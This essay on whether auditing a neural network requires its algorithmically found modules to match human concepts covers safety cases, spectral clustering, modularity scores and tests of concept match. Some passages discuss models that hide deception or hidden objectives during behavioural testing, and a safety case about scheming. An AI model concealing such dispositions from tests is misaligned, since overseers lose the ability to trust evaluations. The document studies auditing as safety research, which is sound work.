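# Whether auditing a neural network requires its modules to match human concepts

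## What a safety audit claims and what a network module is

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by a training process. Nobody can tell what the program will do by reading those numbers, so researchers have looked for ways to break networks into parts that they can study separately. Some methods use an algorithm to group the pieces of a network by how strongly they connect or how similarly they behave, with no information about what people would call the groups. The resulting groups, or modules, often don't match anything that has a name. People who audit AI systems for safety would like to use these modules as evidence, but they disagree about whether someone must first match them to familiar concepts.

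The smallest part that a method works with is a unit, usually a single artificial neuron. A neuron takes in numbers, combines them and passes on one number, its activity. Each connection between two neurons has a weight, which sets how strongly the activity of one feeds into the other. Weights stay fixed after training, while activity changes with every input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes the learned weights as implementing an algorithm that transforms activity step by step into an output. Developers design the training process, but they almost never know what algorithm it produced.

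Some units are easy to interpret. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the example of a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. When a researcher changes its activity, the output shifts towards or away from blue things. But they also report that individual neurons often respond to several concepts that seem unrelated to people, which makes it awkward to label each neuron with one name.

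### Claims, audits and safety cases

A safety claim is a statement about what a system will or will not do under specified conditions. The claim "The model gives no help with nerve agents" is incomplete because it does not specify which users it covers or whether it still holds after someone retrains the model.

An audit examines a model to support or refute such claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit more broadly, as a qualified party's systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true (such as a figure for the computing power used in training), from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system. It reserves the term "frontier AI auditing" for audits by third parties with deep access to non-public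 information, and grades audits on four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the lowest level. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

Companies do much of the examining themselves, though. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a process in which developers' own teams assess capabilities and safeguards, and outsiders may then confirm the results. Here "audit" covers both internal and external examinations, because the problem about modules is the same in each.

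Findings need an argument to connect them to a decision, usually in the form of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. It has objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The scope covers who can access the model and how much later improvement the argument allows for. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the argument has to show otherwise. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides.

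The method comes from older industries, and British nuclear regulation formally introduced it in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have followed the name more closely than the practice. Safety engineers maintain a safety case from early design to decommissioning, whereas AI developers mostly use one to justify a release after development is over. The standard definition that the paper cites also requires a case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". This means that people must be able to understand the argument. The dispute about modules is very close to the question of whether they must also understand every component the argument mentions.

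*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on an outside review of Google DeepMind's public safety case, which argues that a model lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals. The reviewers raised new concerns that affected both the scope of the case and its usefulness for decisions.

### Modules and partitions

A module is a group of units or parameters that an analyst treats as one part of a network. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) represents the network as a graph. The neurons form a set *V*, and each edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, with the absolute value of their connection weight as its strength. A partition divides *V* into modules *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ so that each neuron belongs to exactly one.

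Even a random split of the neurons into two halves would satisfy that definition, so it matters how someone picks the partition. The interesting case here is a data-driven partition, which an algorithm computes from weights, activity or gradients (how much the output would shift if each weight changed slightly) without being given any human categories. Filan and colleagues used only the weights and looked for groups of neurons with strong connections within each group and weak connections between groups. They hoped engineers could inspect the groups one at a time and combine what they learned to understand the whole network.

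That hope needs more than the partition. Sharkey and colleagues split the reverse engineering of a network into three steps, which are decomposing it, describing what the components do, and testing the descriptions. A data-driven partition supplies only the first. Match, the degree to which what a module does coincides with a concept people already have, becomes relevant in the second.

The word "module" has two meanings that can be confused. A structural module is a group of units connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest. A functional module is a group of units that together do one identifiable job. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) divides earlier research in the same way, into work on weights and work on activity or the information in it, and notes that it is unclear how the two kinds of module are related.

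Researchers typically find out what a part does by ablating it, which means switching off or replacing its activity to see what changes. If silencing thirty units ruins a model's arithmetic but doesn't affect its grammar, those units matter for arithmetic. A double dissociation, in which ablating one part harms one ability but not another and ablating a second part does the reverse, is stronger evidence.

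Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used ablation and two other measures to test whether structural modularity leads to functional specialisation. They built a small network from two groups of 25 neurons and gave each group its own image of a handwritten digit. To solve the overall task, the groups needed to exchange only about one bit, on whether the digits were odd or even, so there was an obvious way to divide the work. They then varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that were active. This fraction determines a common score of structural modularity, *Q* = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*), which cannot exceed 0.5. Even with *Q* above 0.4, where fewer than one in nine of the possible cross-connections are active, the groups specialised only weakly, and specialisation rose sharply only near the maximum.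 An auditor therefore cannot infer from sparse connections that a module does a single job. The result does not show how often structure and function diverge in a large model, because this network was very small and specialisation was more likely when neurons were scarce and sub-tasks were clearly separable.

Conversely, two jobs can be separable even when no division of the neurons separates them. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and picked two tasks with no computation in common. They scored how cleanly ablation separated the two tasks. In networks whose neurons used one response function (softplus), dividing up the neurons worked well, scoring 0.59. In networks with another (tanh), it scored 0.00, and a search for a better assignment of neurons reached only 0.08.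 Rotating the space of activity, so that each part became a blend of many neurons, raised the tanh score to 0.37, and a looser transformation raised it to 0.47.

So a partition of neurons can miss existing functional modules, and the units being partitioned may have to be something other than neurons. However, Saha and colleagues told their method which two tasks to separate. Their result shows that human-specified tasks can have separable machinery, but not that an algorithm can find that machinery without being given the categories. Béna and Goodman also warn that studies that damage one part at a time, including double dissociations, can mislead about causes.

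### A customer-service model in eight modules

Suppose a company has trained a language model to answer customers' questions about bills, deliveries and refunds, and claims that the model never deceives users. An auditor with access to the weights runs a clustering algorithm, which groups the model's units by some numerical measure, and gets eight modules. None has an obvious name. One becomes active for refund requests, dates and closing brackets, and ablating it makes the model a little worse at everything.

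The auditor knows which units are in this module, how strongly it connects to the other seven, and what happens to the output without it, but has no word for what it does. The auditor also cannot identify any of the eight modules as the place where deception would happen. People may disagree about whether auditing the company's claim requires the modules to match human concepts simply because they interpret "requires" differently.

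One of these questions is whether it is logically possible to support the claim without matching modules to human concepts. A single sound argument that started from unmatched modules and reached the claim would show that it is. Because "deceive" is a human concept, such an argument has to involve human concepts somewhere, but it might do so at the outputs, by comparing what the model told users with what was true.

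In practice, whether an auditor can manage without a match between modules and human concepts depends on the methods available, so the answer could change from no to yes within a few years. Barez and colleagues think analysis of internal mechanisms is most needed for finding intentions that outputs hide, for verifying that a capability is absent and for guarantees that must hold beyond the inputs tested. They also say the field has not agreed on whether this need will last, since better training might remove the failures that now call for it. Needing to look inside a network is a weaker requirement than needing its parts to match human concepts. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts with no natural human description, and observe that most research concentrates on the ones people readily understand. Some of the present need for a match may therefore reflect what researchers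 have chosen to study.

The person who approves a release may have to rely on the audit without knowing what the modules do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to judge whether that reliance is justified. It distinguishes direct grasp, where the decision-maker can personally reconstruct and defend a part of the argument, from warranted deference, where the decision-maker understands only that part's role and has defensible grounds to trust the people who produced it. Whatever the decision-maker does not understand goes into a register, with a note on whether the decision depends on understanding it. One illustrative entry is the internal mechanism of an evaluation. The decision-maker understands only its role, but the decision needs only its result, so no action is required. If the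 decision did depend on understanding the mechanism, the decision-maker would have to close the gap, justify deferring to someone else or decline to decide.

Under this scheme, a regulator could leave the eight modules unnamed in the register as long as the safety case's only claims about them were results that someone competent had checked. The scheme is still a proposal. Barrett and colleagues worked through it in two scenarios and devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but they have not tried the tests.

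### Four kinds of safety claim

The answer to each question may also depend on what the company claims. "Never deceives users" is a demanding claim, and an auditor would probably examine narrower ones too.

| Kind of claim | What it states | For the customer-service model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bound on outputs | For every input in a stated range, the output stays within stated limits | No message of up to 50 words leads to a refund offer above the price paid |
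| Separation of parts | One part of the network does not affect another part, or a given output | The module active for refund requests has no effect on the delivery dates that the model quotes |
| Sameness of mechanism | The model produced an output through the same kind of processing as on trusted inputs | Today's refusals of refunds arise in the same way as the refusals that staff have checked |
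| Absence of a trait | The model lacks some disposition | The model does not deceive users |

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, sort safety claims by the evidence they need. In their view, behavioural tests are enough to set bounds on bias or robustness and to show that a model has a capability, but not to show that it is free of deception or hidden objectives. A model that hides these during testing produces the same test results as a model without them, so for these claims they want evidence from inside the network.

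Seth and Sankarapu's verdict on bounds looks too generous if the bound is meant to cover every input in a large range, since any set of tests is finite. Barez and colleagues list guarantees beyond the tested inputs among the tasks for internal analysis. The two papers can probably both be right, with Seth and Sankarapu considering moderate, well-specified robustness claims and Barez and colleagues considering stronger guarantees. Seth and Sankarapu do not classify claims about separation or sameness of mechanism. Both are claims about the inside of the network, so matching outputs alone cannot establish them.

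There are two main positions on what a safety audit requires of modules. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) holds that people must be able to understand a model's internal structure before they can base assurance on it. The rival position is that a module can serve as evidence whenever someone can check its role in the argument for a claim, whether or not anyone has a name for the module.

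## How networks are divided into modules by algorithm

The auditor used a clustering algorithm to divide the customer-service model into eight modules. A different algorithm would have produced different modules, and the same algorithm might have done so with a different setting. Anyone using modules as evidence therefore needs to know how the algorithm produces them.

Researchers turned to clustering partly because they hoped to read networks as computer programs. According to *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, a Berkeley doctoral thesis, reading them this way seems to require parts that are largely independent and that carry out distinct, interpretable subroutines. Clustering only looks for independence. It groups the neurons of an ordinary network. Mixture-of-experts models instead have parts that their developers built in, and parameter decomposition splits up the weights.

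### Spectral clustering step by step

Filan and colleagues used an algorithm called spectral clustering, which Shi and Malik had published in 2000 for dividing images into regions. An earlier preprint, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), had already applied it to neural networks, but later researchers adapted the 2021 version. It has five steps:

1. Represent the network as a graph, as before. The edge strength *A*ᵢⱼ is the absolute weight between two neurons in adjacent layers, and zero for all other pairs.
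2. Add up the strengths of all the edges at each neuron. This total is the neuron's degree, *d*ᵢ. The matrix *D* has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
3. Compute the normalised Laplacian, which is the matrix *D*⁻¹(*D* − *A*).
4. Choose a number of clusters, *k*, and find the *k* eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per neuron, that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.
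5. Treat each neuron's *k* numbers as the coordinates of a point, and group the points with the k-means algorithm. K-means places *k* centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

The third step is the least obvious. Suppose every neuron has a number. Multiplying these numbers by the normalised Laplacian gives, for each neuron, its own number minus the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers. If the numbers form an eigenvector, this difference equals the eigenvalue times the neuron's own number. A small eigenvalue therefore means a small difference, so strongly connected neurons have similar numbers. This places them close together as points, and k-means tends to put them in the same cluster.

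Because the graph uses absolute values, a connection that strongly suppresses a neuron counts the same as one that strongly excites it, so a cluster may contain neurons that work against each other. The graph also omits biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs.

Filan and colleagues score the resulting partition by its normalised cut, or n-cut. For each cluster, they take the total strength of the edges that leave it, *W*, and divide by the cluster's volume, which is the sum of its neurons' degrees. Then they add up the results:

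n-cut(*X*₁, …, *X*ₖ) = Σᵢ *W*(*X*ᵢ, all other neurons) / vol(*X*ᵢ)

A low n-cut means strong connections mostly stay inside clusters. Dividing by volume prevents a partition from getting a low n-cut just by splitting off one weakly connected neuron.

For example, a network might have four units, with units 1 and 4 in one layer and units 2 and 3 in the next. The edges 1–2 and 3–4 have strength 5, and the edge 1–3 has strength 1. Units 1 to 4 then have degrees 6, 5, 6 and 5. The split {1, 2}, {3, 4} cuts only the weak edge, and each cluster has volume 11, so the n-cut is 1/11 + 1/11 = 2/11, or about 0.18. The split {1, 3}, {2, 4} cuts both strong edges, and its clusters have volumes 12 and 10, so its n-cut is 10/12 + 10/10, or about 1.83.

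The algorithm finds the better split without comparing the possible splits. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1) gives every unit the same number, so it can't separate them. The next eigenvalue is 1/6, with eigenvector (5, 6, −5, −6). Units 1 and 2 are close together on the positive side and units 3 and 4 on the negative side, so k-means separates the two pairs.

With *k* = 3, the same steps put units 1 and 3 together and leave units 2 and 4 on their own, even though 1 and 3 have the weakest connection in the network. This partition has an n-cut of 2.83, whereas {1, 2}, {3}, {4} has an n-cut of 2.09. Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Spectral clustering instead solves an easier approximation, so it can miss the best partition. An example with four units is too small to show how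 often this happens in real networks. The algorithm is also designed to return as many clusters as the analyst requests, whether or not the network has that many natural groups.

The result can also vary between runs, because k-means starts from random positions. Filan and colleagues found clustering less stable on large image-recognition networks, so they used 100 random starts there instead of the default 10.

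### Comparing trained networks with shuffled ones

If a layer has a few very strong weights and many weak ones, some grouping will probably have a low n-cut by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore made 50 copies of each trained network, randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, and clustered the copies in the same way. Each copy has the same weights in each layer as the original, so a lower n-cut in the original has to come from how training arranged them.

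Their basic test used networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits and divided into 12 clusters. After training, they pruned the networks by removing 90% of the weights. The average n-cut was 8.88, against 9.18 for the shuffled copies. With dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, it was 8.35 against 9.25. Each of these networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled copies.

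When training included a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, the pruned digit networks had a higher average n-cut than their shuffled copies (10.06 against 2.72), meaning they divided less cleanly into modules. After pruning, none of the small convolutional networks (a type designed for images) had a lower n-cut than all its copies. But six large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 copies, sometimes narrowly (4.125 against 4.185 for ResNet-50).

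Filan and colleagues found that some networks had an n-cut near zero because a small group of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. They retrained these networks because they felt the score did not reflect the bulk of the network. An auditor who sees an excellent n-cut should check that it doesn't come from a few nearly disconnected neurons.

Filan and colleagues interpret n-cut in terms of probability. If we pick a cluster at random, then pick one of the edges attached to its neurons, with stronger edges more likely, the probability that the edge leads out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by *k*. In the four-unit example with the good split, this probability is 1 in 11. For the digit networks trained with dropout, which passed the test, it is 8.35/12, or about 70%, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. Training arranged the weights into clusters, but most of the connection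 strength at a typical cluster still leads to other clusters.

Whether a network appears unusually clustered also depends on *k*, the number of clusters. In a further test, Filan and colleagues trained 40 pruned networks and compared each with 320 shuffled copies. With four clusters, 37 of the networks were more strongly clustered than all of their copies. The count was 40 with seven clusters, 39 with ten and zero with two. A test using only two clusters would therefore have found no unusual cluster structure in these networks.

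It is less clear whether the clusters correspond to a division of labour. They do seem to come from learning. Networks that failed to learn a set of random images with random labels were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies, while all ten networks that memorised a smaller random set were more clusterable than theirs. Filan and colleagues then built a task that splits naturally in two, in which the network sees two digits side by side and must give the last digit of their sum. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below that of the shuffled copies, against 0.11 when both sides showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. That fits the idea that clusters form around separate tasks. The idea also predicts that networks trained on a mix of two kinds of image, digits and sets of lines to count, would have a lower n-cut than networks trained on each kind alone, but they did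 not.

### Training a network to have separate clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured directly how much connection remains between clusters. Their measure of clusterability, *C*, applies to the weights *W*ᵢⱼ between two adjacent layers:

*C* = (sum of *W*ᵢⱼ² over pairs in the same cluster) / (sum of *W*ᵢⱼ² over all pairs)

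Squaring gives large weights more influence. The good split of the four-unit network has *C* = 50/51, or about 0.98. Assigning neurons to *k* equal clusters at random would give a *C* of around 1/*k*.

Golechha and colleagues adapted spectral clustering to a single layer and applied it to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With two clusters, *C* was 0.6, where chance is 0.5. They also tried grouping by gradients, on the theory that weights which change together during training belong to the same mechanism. This helped, but the clusters remained "highly enmeshed". For Pythia-70m, a small language model, *C* was 0.60 with two clusters and 0.24 with four, where chance is 0.25.

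This result is compatible with what Filan and colleagues found. A network can be more clustered than its shuffled copies even when most of its clusters' connections lead to other clusters. A safety claim that needs one part to be isolated from another depends more on the connections between those parts than on the comparison with shuffled copies.

Since ordinary training didn't produce separate clusters, Golechha and colleagues trained for them. They added a term to the training objective that rewards a high *C*, so the network weakens connections between clusters while it learns its task. They cut each layer into equal blocks, usually four, and let the network adapt to them. They didn't need a clustering algorithm to choose the blocks, because starting from the gradient-based groups gave only a slight advantage that disappeared during training.

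In Pythia-70m, *C* with four clusters rose from 0.24 to 0.97 after two passes through the fine-tuning data. A tiny network built like a language model and trained on modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder) solved its task completely with every component fully separated.

The separation made circuits smaller. A circuit is the part of a network that a particular behaviour depends on. For each CIFAR-10 class, Golechha and colleagues removed connections that made no difference to performance and counted the remaining parameters. Circuits in ordinarily trained networks had 61.25% more parameters, on average, than those in the separated networks. By the paper's count, connections between clusters made up less than 0.4% of all parameters, so their removal alone cannot explain the difference. Training probably reorganised the circuits themselves. Smaller circuits would give an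 auditor less to examine for each behaviour, but Golechha and colleagues measured circuit size only in small image networks because the procedure takes a lot of computation.

They did not find that the clusters specialised more than groups of neurons in an ordinary network. They ablated one cluster to see whether a task needed it, or all the others to see whether that cluster was enough alone. In the separated CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but groups of neurons in the ordinary network also specialised in particular classes. In a version of the language model Gemma that they fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the clusters hardly specialised by topic with or without the extra training, and the separated model performed worse.

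So developers can make parts of a network nearly independent without giving them more recognisable jobs. Golechha and colleagues suggest they may have looked for specialisation at the wrong level of detail. Their tests also used human-supplied classes and topics, and a cluster might do a consistent job that matches none of them.

### Clustering by activity

A second family of methods records activity on a set of inputs and groups neurons with similar activity. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) did this in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* by changing only how the procedure above sets edge strength. They used the square of the Spearman correlation between two neurons, which measures how closely their activity levels follow the same ranking across a set of images. Any two neurons can now have an edge, even if they are several layers apart. A different set of images could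 give different clusters.

Hod and colleagues compared these activity-based clusters with clusters based on weights. They ablated each cluster's neurons one layer at a time and checked whether accuracy fell more than when they ablated the same number of random neurons from that layer. Both methods found more highly important groups than chance would explain, although the typical group was often no more important than a random one. Clustering by weights gave the stronger result in fully connected digit networks, and clustering by activity did in small convolutional ones. Neither method was clearly better overall, which Hod and colleagues found somewhat surprising because the weight-based method doesn't use the network's activity.

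Two partitions can score equally well and still put different neurons together. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording checked the membership of the groups themselves. They trained 249 small digit-recognition networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and defined the similarity of two neurons in four ways:

- Their activity varies together across inputs.
- The same small changes to the input affect both.
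- Small changes to either neuron affect the final layer in the same way.
- The effect of one neuron on the training error depends on the activity of the other, as measured by the second derivative ∂²*L*/∂*h*ᵢ∂*h*ⱼ, where *L* is the error and *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the two activities.

The first two are upstream measures, which depend on what drives the neurons. The last two are downstream measures, which depend on what the neurons affect. Lange and colleagues used each with and without a correction for differences in scale, making eight measures.

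To form the groups, they maximised *Q*, the modularity score that Béna and Goodman also used. *Q* is the share of total similarity that falls inside groups, minus the share expected if similarity were spread according to each neuron's total similarity. For the good split of the four-unit network, with edge strength as similarity, *Q* is 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41. Maximising *Q* also determines the number of groups, so the analyst no longer has to pick *k*, but the result depends on how *Q* defines expected similarity. The method rarely found more than six groups in a layer.

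Upstream measures mostly agreed with each other about which neurons belong together, and so did downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. Suppose two neurons in the customer-service model both become active when a customer mentions a refund, but one makes an apology more likely and the other lowers the amount offered. An upstream method would probably put them in the same module and a downstream method in different ones, and neither grouping would be wrong.

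Lange and colleagues also found this disagreement in 500 untrained networks, and training slightly reduced it, so training doesn't cause it. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was also present before training. So if two downstream methods find the same module, that is weak evidence that the network learned it.

Lange and colleagues' results on dropout are another reason to be careful with high scores. They expected dropout to lower *Q* by spreading functions over many neurons, but it raised *Q* more than any other technique they tried. The neurons became near-copies of one another, apparently so that one could replace another that was switched off. Lange and colleagues think this may also explain why dropout made the networks of Filan and colleagues more clusterable. A clear module may therefore be a set of duplicate neurons rather than a component with a distinct job.

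These networks were all small, and Lange and colleagues are unsure whether digit recognition has a meaningful modular solution. I still expect upstream and downstream groupings to differ in larger models, because units that are active on the same inputs can have different effects.

### Choosing and reporting a partition

Work on language models has the same dependence. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, fix the number of modules in advance. A module they label "Algorithmic Programming" in a ten-module partition splits into several in a twenty-module one. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found that no single setting for group size suited every mechanism. With the best setting, their groups accounted for at least one layer's contribution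 to the prediction on 5.7% of new prompts. Pooling the groups from six settings raised this to 10.3%, but pooled groups can overlap, so they no longer form a partition. Shilov and colleagues point out that a neuron may take part in several mechanisms, in which case any method that assigns it to only one group will misdescribe part of the model.

The number of modules in a model therefore depends on the auditor's choice of method and settings, unlike the number of layers. One auditor found eight modules in the customer-service model. Another auditor, using a different method or settings, might find twelve, and might not find the module for refund requests, dates and closing brackets.

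How much the choice of partition matters depends on the claim. "Ablating these 400 neurons does not change the delivery dates that the model quotes" is about a fixed list of neurons, so anyone with access can test it on stated inputs without knowing how they were chosen. "No module affects both refunds and delivery dates" is about every module in a partition, and it could be false with eight modules but true with eighty because smaller groups tend to do less. Such a claim has no definite meaning until the auditor specifies the partition, either by publishing which neurons are in each module or by giving the similarity measure, the algorithm, the number of modules or the rule that set it, the data, and the random starting points.

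The auditor should also explain the choice of partition. A developer could try fifty partitions and report the one in which the claim holds. Fixing the partition before running the tests would prevent this, and repeating the tests on several reasonable partitions would show whether the result depends on the choice. Comparing the modules with random groups of the same size, like those Hod and colleagues used, would show whether the clustering contributed anything.

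An auditor can justify a partition without showing that its modules match human concepts. If the claim is about what a group of neurons can make the model do, a downstream measure is more relevant than an upstream one. If the claim is that two parts are separate, the auditor can choose a partition with few connections between them and report how much connection remains.

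## What it means for a module to match a human concept

Once an auditor has chosen a partition, calling one of its modules "the refunds module" is a further claim. People use such labels loosely, and each meaning needs its own evidence. The label might mean that the module is active when refunds come up, that the model handles refunds badly without it, or that someone who knows only the label can predict what the module will do.

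### Three tests of match

In the weakest test, people sort inputs into categories, such as refund requests and all other messages, and the auditor checks whether the module's activity separates the inputs in the same way. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Network Dissection, which compares hidden units with a fixed vocabulary of visual concepts such as objects, textures and colours.

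Overlap shows that information about the category reaches the module, but not that the model uses it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, a thought experiment in which a copy of a language model has one extra neuron. The neuron's activity is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. It overlaps perfectly with gender, but it can't affect the output because it has no outgoing connections.

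A stronger test is selective damage, in which the auditor ablates the module and checks that the model gets worse at the category but not at other things. The extra neuron fails because ablating it changes nothing. The customer-service module for refund requests, dates and closing brackets fails because ablating it makes the model slightly worse at everything. But a failure is not always conclusive. As Sutter and colleagues point out, language models can compensate for ablated parts, so a module may do a job in normal operation and still look unnecessary.

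The most demanding test is whether someone can predict the module's behaviour from a verbal description of it. One person writes down what the module does. Another person, who has only the description, predicts when the module will be active and what ablating it will change, on inputs that were not used to write the description.

A module can pass the ablation test but fail this one. Suppose ablating a module ruins the replies to 50 refund requests and leaves the replies to 50 delivery questions intact, so the auditor describes the module as "handles refunds". But every refund request in the set happened to quote an order number, no delivery question did, and the module actually copies order numbers into replies. Based on the description, the auditor would wrongly predict that ablation will harm the reply to a refund request without an order number and spare the reply to a delivery question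 with one.

To count as a match, the description also has to be short and use a concept people already have. A list of 400 conditions might predict the module's behavior perfectly, but it would only show that people can describe the module.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adapts related criteria from Jacqueline Harding's work for when a pattern of activity represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, which corresponds to overlap, and the model must use that information, which corresponds to ablation. The activity must also be able to misrepresent the property. If an auditor copies a module's activity from a refund request into the processing of a delivery question, the model should start to treat the question as a refund request. This third criterion doesn't require a description,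 so a module could meet it without having a name.

How well a description predicts behaviour depends on who uses it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to a small language model and adjusted only that word's internal representation until it triggered a behaviour, such as one-sentence answers. Then they asked the model what the word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description. Across seven behaviours, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples, and the descriptions closed an average of 83%. Some descriptions did much worse. For example, one new word made the model overuse "like" as much as the training examples did, but its description closed only 32% of the gap.

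When Hewitt and colleagues asked a language model for synonyms of their word for one-sentence answers, it offered "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the model's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened another model's replies. Few English speakers would have predicted this. They studied words, not modules, but an auditor who lets a language model judge descriptions of modules could have the same problem. The language model might be able to use a description that means nothing to people, so testing whether a module matches a human concept requires a human to make predictions from the description.

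### Scoring overlap with the adjusted Rand index

Researchers often summarise the overlap between several modules and several categories in one number, the adjusted Rand index. It compares two groupings of the same items by looking at every pair of items.

Suppose an auditor has eight tasks for the customer-service model, and people put four under money and four under delivery. The auditor finds which of two modules matters more for each task, which sorts the tasks into two clusters of four. The index is 1 if the clusters match the human categories, and it falls below 1 if each cluster contains one task from the wrong category.

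Eight tasks make 28 pairs. Each human category contains 6 pairs, so people put 12 pairs together, and the clusters also put 12 pairs together. Only 6 pairs are together in both groupings, 3 from each cluster's three correctly placed tasks. Some agreement would happen by chance. If the clusters had nothing to do with the categories, the expected number would be 12 × 12 / 28, or about 5.14. The index is the agreement above chance, as a share of the most there could be:

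adjusted Rand index = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected) = (6 − 5.14) / (12 − 5.14) = 0.125

The fall from 1 to 0.125 looks harsh when six of the eight tasks are still in the right place, but the possible splits show why it is reasonable. There are 35 ways to divide eight tasks into two clusters of four:

| Tasks in each cluster | Pairs together in both groupings | Index | Number of splits |
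| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 from one category | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 from one category, 1 from the other | 6 | 0.125 | 16 |
| 2 from each category | 4 | −0.167 | 18 |

The index is adjusted so that its average over all 35 splits is exactly zero. But 17 of the 35 splits score 0.125 or more, so a random split would score at least that high almost half the time. With so few tasks, a score of 0.125 is hardly evidence of a match.

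The index also depends on the number of items. With 40 tasks in each category and one from each in the wrong cluster, it is about 0.90. An auditor should therefore report the number of tasks and how often random splits score at least as high. A low index is evidence only against the classification the auditor chose. The same two clusters might exactly match another familiar distinction, such as the one between questions about past orders and questions about future ones.

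### Importance and coherence

In 2021, Hod and colleagues called a network locally specialised if its modules, or groups of neurons, do sub-tasks that people can understand. Checking this directly would require a person to study every module, so they tried to assess it using two quantities that a computer can calculate.

The first, importance, is the measure behind their comparison of clustering methods: the test accuracy that a network loses without the group. The second, coherence, is meant to capture whether the neurons in a group work on the same thing. They measured it in three ways:

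- Class range: they calculate the loss of accuracy separately for each class of image, and subtract the smallest loss from the largest. A group that matters only for recognising trucks has a large range.
- Visualisation score: they adjust an image until it excites the group as strongly as possible, and record the group's total activity. A high score means that one image can strongly excite the group as a whole.
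- Output entropy: they show that same image to the network and measure how widely its predictions spread over the classes. Low entropy means that the image looks like one particular class.

They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer and converted its rank into a percentile *p*. A group that beats all 19 has a *p* of 0.025, and one in the middle has a *p* of about 0.5. For each network, they then averaged −log *p* over the groups. The average expected by chance is 0.98. A group that beats all 19 contributes 3.69, so a few outstanding groups can raise the average even if most are ordinary. To see how the typical group did, they also averaged 2*x*/(*x* + μ), where *x* is the group's result and μ is the mean result of its random groups. A value of 1 means no difference between the group and that mean.

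VGG-16, a large image-recognition network, shows the general pattern. With clusters based on weights across the whole network, the first statistic was 2.54 for importance and 1.72 for the visualisation score, both well above chance, but only 0.49 for class range. The second measure implies that the typical cluster was roughly 50% more important than a random group, that its best image activated it about 9% more strongly, and that its class range was about a third narrower.

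Across all the networks, the two measures that involve image classes showed significant coherence in almost no conditions. In all five networks with class-range measurements, the average cluster was less class-specific than random groups. The clusters did well only on the coherence measure that uses no human categories.

That is evidence only against a match with image classes. A class is the network's final answer, and a cluster might match a different human concept, such as fur or wheels, which many classes share. Duplicate neurons could also explain the visualisation score. Neurons like those that Lange and colleagues found after dropout would all respond to the same image, and clustering by activity favours neurons that respond together. Hod and colleagues recommend their measures only for finding groups that deserve closer study. The measures do not identify what a group does, so someone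 still has to describe its function and test that description.

### Existing, learnable and alien concepts

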